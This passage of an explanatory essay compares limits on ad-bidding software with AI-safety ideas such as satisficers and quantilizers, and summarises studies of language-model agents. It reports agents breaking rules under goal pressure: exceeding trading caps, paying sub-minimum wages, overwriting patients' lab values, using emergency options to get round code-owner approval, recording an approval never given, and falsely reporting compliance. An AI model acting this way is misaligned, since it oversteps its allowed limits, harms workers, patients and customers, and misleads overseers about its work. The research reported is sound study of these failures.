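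Advantage+ was 9% ahead of manual campaigns halfway through the average test but behind by the end. Haus thinks Advantage+ finds people who are about to buy anyway, while manual campaigns bring in more customers who buy later. These results support keeping some control over a campaign, but they do not show whether a cost cap helps. Haus lists bid strategies among the questions it still has to study.

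In Hopkins's comparison, advertisers who used Maximize conversions without a target had a better ROAS and a lower cost per conversion than those who set one. Bid caps had no consistent effect, though among CPA-focused strategies, those with caps had almost twice the cost per conversion of those without. She suspects that many advertisers set their limits poorly.

The advertisers in each group also differ, and this seems to affect the study's results. Google Ads coach Jyll Saskin Gales points out in the same article that Target CPA campaigns had the lowest CPA of any strategy. Maximize conversions with a target bids in the same way, so the difference in CPA between the two strategies must come from who uses them and what targets they enter. The same may be true of the difference between campaigns with and without limits.

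Common Thread Collective asked a narrower question, whether Meta delivers the figure that the advertiser enters.

| Meta control | Actual result compared with the figure entered | Accounts that missed it by more than 5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum ROAS | Return at 96.5% of the target | 67% |
| Cost cap | Cost at 140% of the cap ($108 against $78) | 75% |
| Bid cap | Cost at 123% of the cap | Not given |

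The minimum ROAS looks accurate only when the accounts are combined. Two-thirds of them fell short of their targets by more than 5%, and the accounts that beat their targets offset the shortfall. Holiday believes the agency came to favor this control because it worked better more often, so the sample may overrepresent accounts where it works well.

The agency says cost caps overshoot because prices vary within a shop. Varied prices make it hard to choose a good cap, but they don't explain why a purchase costs more than the cap, because a cost cap counts every purchase equally. Faris suggests that Meta bids over a wide range at first and narrows it as data arrive, which would make small campaigns miss their caps by the most. The overshoot of bid caps is more informative because, if no bid exceeds the cap per expected purchase, the average cost can exceed the cap only when there are fewer purchases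 than predicted or some go unrecorded.

On its other page, the agency reports a larger sample of nearly $1.5 billion from 320 accounts in four months. That is more than the nearly $800 million it says there that it manages in a year, so the $200 million sample is safer to rely on.

None of this shows whether capped campaigns earn more. According to Motion, which sells software for analyzing ads, caps carry little risk, but some buyers believe they steer ads toward people who would have bought anyway and keep an advertiser from finding ads that could reach a much larger audience. Other buyers reject the claim that caps keep advertisers from finding such ads.

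### How users of caps loosen them

Buyers who use cost controls keep adjusting them. When the actual cost exceeds a cost cap, Common Thread Collective's staff lower the cap step by step until the actual cost is acceptable. The agency has since turned this into a formula based on an expected cost of 154% of the cap, so a buyer who wants to pay $100 per purchase enters a cap of about $65.

Other routines raise the cap. Echelonn's *The 4 scenarios every Meta advertiser hits with Cost Caps*, a practitioner newsletter, recommends starting at the account's average CPA or a little below. If results are good but the budget is not fully spent, the buyer raises the cap by $1 at a time until the whole budget is spent. On the price list with fifty conversions, a shop with a $400 budget and a $6 cap starts with 20 conversions for $120. After four increases, the cap is $10, the shop spends all $400, and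 its last conversions cost $16 each. The only limit on the increases is that results must stay good. In the newsletter's example, with a $100 order and a ROAS target of 2, that limit would be a CPA of $50.

Competition is another reason to loosen a target. Tony Chopp, who oversees media buying at Common Thread Collective, explains on the agency's podcast that the business willing to pay most for a customer wins the auction. The agency therefore asks how low it can set a ROAS target and still make money. This goes too far for a shop whose customers buy only once, because a break-even target leaves no profit. The advice makes more sense for a subscription business, which earns its profit on later orders. As each advertiser loosens its target, prices rise for the others, who then have the same reason to loosen theirs.

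### Fixed budgets and loose targets

Until August 2026, a Google advertiser whose budget could not grow could also set a loose target and rely on the budget to control costs. Search Engine Journal describes a campaign with a $50 target that has brought in leads at $35 for a year. The campaign spends its whole budget and the business doesn't want to spend more, so nobody has a reason to change the target.

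Some advertisers set loose targets deliberately. Joey Bidner, the critic who ran his best accounts this way, argued that loose targets gave the software freedom to explore, in a post quoted in Bharadwaj's *Google's August 17 Bidding Change*. In the formal model, a slack target gives no such freedom because it has no effect on the bids. Rob Johnston, a consultant, replied to Bidner that a loose target did provide a ceiling in case the market got worse. When competition increased, the software could let the cost per lead rise within the loose target. With a target that matches last month's results, a person has to notice the change and raise the target by hand.

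Gales saw little to complain about, since an advertiser who wants a $5 CPA can enter $5. Nils Rooijmans, another practitioner, answered that the number in the bid strategy is not always the number the business cares about. Bharadwaj reports an exchange showing that a single target cannot express a range of acceptable costs, as the old combination of settings could. Chris Ridley's client would accept any cost between $30 and $50 per conversion, was paying $35, and had entered $50 as an upper limit. Ridley asked whether the cost would now rise toward $50. Ginny Marvin confirmed that the campaign would perform closer to $50 and recommended entering $35.

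Advertisers have since had to do by hand what a slack target used to do for them. Google says that one adjustment to match recent results should cause no noticeable disruption, but Aaron Levy of Optmyzr advised changing targets slowly and watching the effect. Optmyzr now sells a rule that automates this. It finds budget-limited campaigns that have beaten their targets over the last 7, 30 and 90 days, then gradually tightens each target toward actual performance. Bharadwaj describes the rule as acting only on campaigns that are beating their targets, so it does not solve Johnston's problem of a target that becomes too tight when prices rise.

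Some advertisers apparently raised their ROAS targets even though the August change did not affect them. According to Rijo, the hosts of Smarter Ecommerce's podcast thought these advertisers were giving up clicks. On the price list, an advertiser with an ample budget who cuts a $10 target to $8 buys 30 conversions instead of 40. If each conversion is worth $18 to her, her profit falls from $320 to $300, although her reported cost per conversion drops by a fifth.

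## What the ad case can and cannot show about AI agents with bounded goals

When one advertiser loosens its target, prices rise for the others, and they have a reason to do the same. Some writers on AI safety worry that competition weakens limits in general. They argue that an agent that stops at a limit loses business to one that doesn't, so either the limited agents disappear or their owners remove the limits to keep up. Scott Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch" (2014) is the best-known statement of this worry. It describes competitions in which each side gives up something it values to get ahead, the others follow, and nobody gains.

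Another worry is that an agent with a modest goal may pursue it by drastic means, even without competition and even if nobody changes the limits.

### How a modest goal can go wrong

*Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) describes a satisficer that needs only an expected total of nine paperclips. It can stop once it is 90% sure it has built ten. A maximizer with an unlimited goal would turn everything it could reach into paperclips, and one whose goal was capped at ten would keep recounting them to become a little more certain that it had ten.

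Armstrong's objection concerns a satisficer that can rewrite itself. An agent that maximizes paperclips can expect to make at least as many as one that satisfices, so becoming a maximizer is one way to reach the threshold, and often an easy one. Building a second agent that maximizes would work too. The satisficer's rule gives it no reason to prefer a gentler plan, but no reason to prefer the drastic one either, so the title slightly overstates the objection. GreaterWrong's *Satisficer* index lists three more posts by Armstrong from March 2015, including "Satisficers' undefined behaviour".

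The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a similar argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). An AI told to make a million paperclips can never be completely certain that it has done so, and may keep spending resources on checking. Letting it stop at 95% certainty doesn't solve the problem, because an enormous project that makes success almost certain also meets that threshold.

Both arguments depend on what else the agent can do. The house seller in Simon's example can only accept or refuse offers, so satisficing is harmless there.

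### Choosing at random among the good options

In 2015, Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI alignment nonprofit, proposed another kind of limited agent, called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains the motive with the example of a program told to win money on the stock market. If its goal counts only the winnings, the program ignores whether it causes a crash.

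A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which lists the actions a trusted person might take and the probability of each. It ranks these actions by how well they serve its goal, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random.

Suppose a careful ad buyer is equally likely to choose any of 100 plans. The first plan brings 1 sale, the second brings 2, and so on up to 99. The last plan breaks the sales tracking, which then reports 500 sales, although the plan brings none and costs the shop $10,000. The table compares three ways of choosing by reported sales.

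| Method | Average real sales | Expected loss from the faulty plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copy the careful buyer | 49.5 | $100 |
| Quantilizer that keeps the top 10% | 85.5 | $1,000 |
| Maximizer | 0 | $10,000 |

The quantilizer is ten times as likely as the buyer to choose the faulty plan. In general, it makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as in the base distribution, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times what the trusted person would cause. This holds even for harms nobody thought to list. *When to use quantilization* describes Taylor's proof that, among agents that satisfy such a bound, the quantilizer scores best on its goal. Copying the person is the special case where q is 100%.

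The bound helps only if the trusted person rarely does harm, and it weakens with repetition. If the agent draws a new plan each day for 30 days, it has a 96% chance of choosing the faulty one at least once, compared with 26% for the buyer. Competition may also tempt an owner to lower q, because the quantilizer averages 85.5 real sales while the best honest plan brings 99. Lowering q helps only if no faulty plan ranks near the top. In this example, cutting q from 10% to 5% raises average reported sales from 135.5 to 178, but real sales fall to 78. *Explained simply quantilizers* treats q as a setting that trades safety for capability, and notes that quantilizers are still only theoretical.

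Bidders trained on records of past campaigns partly resemble quantilizers. Gao and colleagues' program, for example, keeps its proposals close to what the data support, but it then favors the proposal that looks best instead of picking one at random.

More recent work drops maximizing. *Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs* begins with agents that try to make the expected value of some variable equal a given target. Google's August 2026 rule treats a cost target in much the same way. A target helps only if it applies to what the person wants. Software that aimed for ten bookings would serve the plumber with ten free appointments well, but software that aims for $10 per booking would not let the plumber benefit from a cheaper market.

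### Why advertisers' limits have lasted

Limited bidders remain in ad auctions. In 2025, more than half of the large campaigns in Adalysis's sample used a target CPA, although the advertisers could have chosen to maximize volume.

One reason is that the advertiser who sets the limit also pays for the ads and keeps the proceeds, so a target that is too loose reduces her own profit. A rival without a target can win auctions from her, but it has to pay for them itself. Under competition, advertisers therefore lose out when their limits are too loose as well as when they are too tight, and the general worry leaves out the losses from loose limits.

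Who pays when the software exceeds a limit or misses a target also matters. Google absorbs charges above its spending limits, so it has a strong reason to stop campaigns on time. It has less reason to prevent missed cost targets, because the advertiser bears that loss. An anecdote about an AI agent is consistent with this. Briefly's *'We got scared'*, a summary of an interview with an unnamed advertising executive, describes an agent that set up and ran customers' campaigns and spent a few thousand dollars in one go. The firm feared that an extra zero on that amount could put it out of business, and shut the agent down after two days.

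The last reason is that a separate system, Google's billing, tracks the money whatever the bidder does. Agents built on language models need the same arrangement, since Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *BAGEN* that such agents judge their own spending unreliably. They define a budget-aware agent as one that predicts a range for its remaining budget at each step and warns when it is unlikely to finish. Among five leading agents, general ability correlated only weakly with this skill (about 0.35).

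The meter also has to stop a call before it exceeds the budget. *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogs 63 incidents in which language-model agents overran their budgets. One widely available meter records a call's cost only after the call finishes, so it can block the next call but not the one that breaks the budget. A program that estimated the cost in advance never overshot in 90 test runs, though these involved tiny sums. At Kuaishou, Wu and colleagues put ordinary code between the language model and the bidder. The code restricts every limit the model proposes to a permitted range, whatever the model's reasoning.

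These reasons apply less well when one party gains from an agent's actions and another bears the costs. The table compares two advertising limits with two legal rules that an AI agent might face.

| Limit | Who sets it | Who loses if the agent breaks it | Who checks it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Campaign budget | Advertiser | Google, beyond its spending limits | Google's billing system |
| Target CPA | Advertiser | Advertiser | Google, from reported sales |
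| Minimum wage, for an agent that sets pay | Government | Worker | A labor inspector, perhaps much later |
| Honest product claims, for an agent that writes ads | Government | Customer | A regulator, if someone complains |

In the last two rows, the company running the agent gains from a violation unless someone catches it. Competition then works as the pessimists describe, because a company that obeys the rule has higher costs than one that doesn't. In advertising, for example, a budget protects the advertiser's money but not customers misled by the ad.

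### Language models with a goal and a rule

Several recent experiments gave language-model agents a performance goal and a rule that conflicted with it. In *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, Ling, Han and Wang (2026) tested eight models on 828 cases in which an agent trades, quotes prices, advises clients, sets wages or runs an online platform. All eight broke rules, in 8.5% to 40.6% of their actions.

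One task capped how much of a risky asset a trading agent could hold. When a user explicitly asked to exceed the cap, no model complied. But when the agent had only a return target and nobody had mentioned exceeding the cap, two models exceeded it in 92% and 94% of cases, and two others did so in more than 30%.

In a longer test, the agents worked through 30 rounds, and the target became harder to meet every ten rounds until no lawful action could meet it. In the wage task, for example, the cost goal fell to 2,200 yuan, below the legal minimum of 2,320. A control group kept the original target.

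| Average share of actions that broke the rule | Rounds 1–10 | Rounds 11–20 | Rounds 21–30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trading, rising target | 0% | 87.5% | 84.0% |
| Wage setting, tightening target | 0% | 0% | 43.8% |
| Both tasks, fixed target | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Results varied widely around the averages. GPT-5.4 broke the trading cap every time in the later rounds but never paid an illegal wage. The rates also leave out cases in which an agent took no action, so they may overstate how often models break the rules. But the evidence is strong for what it covers, because code checked each number against the rule and the control group differed only in its target.

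The goals in these tests were bounded. An agent with a return target has a threshold to reach, as a satisficer does, and it broke the rule to reach it. An autobidder's goal has no upper bound, but it also has no minimum to meet, and buying nothing satisfies both its budget and its cost ceiling. If an advertiser sets a target CPA below anything the market offers, the software buys little or nothing, and it is up to a person to raise the target.

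*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) shows a quota having the same effect. In one of its 40 scenarios, an agent has to invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to a clinical trial. Its database holds 55 patients, of whom 30 qualify. The other 25 have a lab result of 10.5, above the cut-off of 10.0. One model, Minimax M2.7, treated these results as probable data entry errors and overwrote all 25 with lower values.

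The current version of the benchmark covers 12 models. Claude Opus 4.7 broke no rules in its 80 runs, while Grok 4.20 broke them in 62.8% of its runs, and most of the others did so in at least 25%. Each scenario comes in two versions, one that orders the agent to reach the result and one that only mentions how much depends on it. Of 473 such pairs, 109 had violations in both versions, 50 only in the version with the order, and 30 only in the version without it, so most of the misconduct did not depend on a direct order. When asked afterwards to judge their own runs, seven of the 11 models that had broken rules called at least 82% of their violations unethical, so knowing the rule was evidently not enough to prevent violations.

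These figures do not measure how often deployed agents misbehave. The scenarios are artificial, and a panel of four AI models scored them with no human check. Small changes in setting also had large effects. The same models manipulated data in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal article, but in only 4.5% when preparing a similar grant application.

Where the agent finds the rule also matters. In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues at Naver (2026) built 97 office tasks that an agent could finish only by breaking a rule, and ran 12 open models on them. In one version, the user stated the rule along with the task. In another, the same rule was in a company document that the task pointed to. In some runs, the researchers also told the agent to see the task through, and sent it back to work up to six times if it stopped early.

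| Runs that broke the rule | User states the rule | Rule in a document |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No pressure to finish | 4.7% | 32.2% |
| Pressure to finish | 8.5% | 43.6% |

The agents had seldom overlooked the rule. In 98.3% of the document violations under pressure, the agent had been shown the rule before it first used a work tool. Results again varied widely by model, from 1.0% for GLM 5.3 to 89.7% for gpt-oss-120b. Lee and colleagues tested no proprietary models. They used code to determine whether a violation had occurred.

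An advertiser's target is like a rule that the user states. The advertiser sets both the target and the goal through the same channel, and the bid formula contains both. Rules that protect other people more often appear in a document, where these agents ignored rules most.

Li and colleagues recommend training agents to treat rules as limits on which plans are available, rather than as penalties to weigh against success. Tests of ad bidders support this. In Yang and colleagues' simulations, the bidder that explicitly checked its cost target broke it far less often than the Decision Transformer that learned about the target only through its reward.

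### Training for the market

In these experiments the goal was part of the task. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studied what happens when competition shapes the model itself. El and Zou had two small language models write sales pitches for real products, showed pairs of pitches to 20 simulated customers, and trained each model on the pitches that most customers preferred. In one variant, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments.

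Llama, one of the two models, won 55.9% of contests against its untrained self after the second kind of training. Human readers agreed, choosing the trained model's text in 520 of 925 comparisons. The share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. That is a 14% increase, but on 1,024 test products it comes to about three more misleading pitches, which chance could explain. (The paper's abstract pairs this 14% with a sales gain from the other kind of training.)

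El and Zou also trained the models on election messages and social media posts. Harmful content increased in 18 of 20 comparisons across the three settings. The largest increase was in the other model, Qwen, whose share of posts with disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. Llama's share fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. The experiment gives some support to the idea that training for approval makes models less honest, even when they are instructed to be honest. It doesn't show honest sellers losing a market to dishonest ones, since each model competed only with versions of itself.

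El and Zou explain that the incentive exists because a misleading claim usually harms the public, while the company that deployed the model pays only if a court holds it liable.

Breaking rules can be a losing strategy when the company does pay for it. In *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026), 15 models ran a simulated import business, controlling its stock, prices and advertising. The simulation charged heavy fines for trading without the required permits. Weaker models committed such violations, left capital idle and earned poor margins. Of all runs, 51% lost money, and the best strategy designed by human experts earned more than twice the best model's average. The agents broke rules through incompetence, and doing so hurt their results. However, the designers chose the fines, and real penalties may be smaller or arrive later.

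### A bidder can only bid

The ad bidder's good record is due in large part to how little it can do. Its only action is to choose a bid. It cannot acquire money or computing power, rewrite its own objective, or build another bidder, so it cannot carry out Armstrong's drastic plan. It is already a maximizer within its limits, and the most extreme thing it can do is buy every conversion those limits allow.

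The office agents had more freedom to act. In many tasks the tools offered an emergency option meant for other circumstances, and misusing it was the most common way to break a rule. Gemma 4 26B needed a code owner's approval to merge a software change. It used an emergency option to make a reviewer who had already approved the change an interim code owner, and the merge went through. Muse Glimmer 30B recorded an approval that a finance chief had never given. Lee and colleagues point to OpenAI's report on an attack on the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, in which agents trained to be persistent rarely gave up and increasingly used forbidden methods on tasks they couldn't solve.

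Advertisers are starting to use agents of this broader kind. Technically's *I Let Claude Code Autonomously Run Ads for a Month* describes a marketer giving Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, control of a newsletter's Meta ads for 31 days. The agent was told to find subscribers as cheaply as possible, ideally under $2.50 each. It made the images, built landing pages, published and paused campaigns, and decided how to spend the budget, while the marketer typed one command each morning. The marketer reports that the month did not go entirely as planned. The loose $2.50 goal is a much weaker limit than a target CPA, which enters the formula for every bid. An agent that writes its own ads and pages can also lower its cost per subscriber by promising more than the newsletter delivers, which an autobidder cannot do.

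Agencies have begun tests with larger clients. Digiday's *Butler/Till's first agentic media buying tests cut media and supply chain costs* covers a campaign for a drinks company in which a buying agent reportedly cut intermediaries' fees by more than 80%. The figure comes from the agency and its technology partner, and it doesn't show whether the agent respected its limits.

Google and advertisers, not the bidding software, loosened the limits in the ad market. Google did so through its menus and its August 2026 rule, and advertisers did so by accepting looser targets or raising their own caps. After each of these changes, a bidder that followed its instructions perfectly would have paid more per conversion.

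### Precedent or warning

On the hopeful reading, autobidding shows that a powerful optimizer can work within limits for years in a competitive market without being a satisficer. Its designers left the goal open-ended and put their effort into the limits. Some rules that protect other people could be handled the same way. A payroll system that rejected any wage under 2,320 yuan would have stopped every illegal payment in Ling and colleagues' test, whatever the agent's cost goal. This works for a wage floor or a trading cap because code can check it before the action takes effect. Honesty is harder because there is no comparable way to count misleading claims as they occur, and an agent's own account is a poor substitute. In 12 of 20 sampled violations by Gemma 4 26B, the final report stated that the model had followed the rule.

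The ad case is a warning about the people in charge of an agent's limits. The bidder did not disobey the advertiser, but the company that runs it earns more when her limits are looser, designs the settings she chooses from, and reports whether the bidder has met her limits. Companies that sell AI agents and charge by use would have a similar interest in larger budgets and longer tasks. Their customers could compare providers and leave, as advertisers can, but the people a rule protects are often not customers, so they can't put pressure on the company by leaving.
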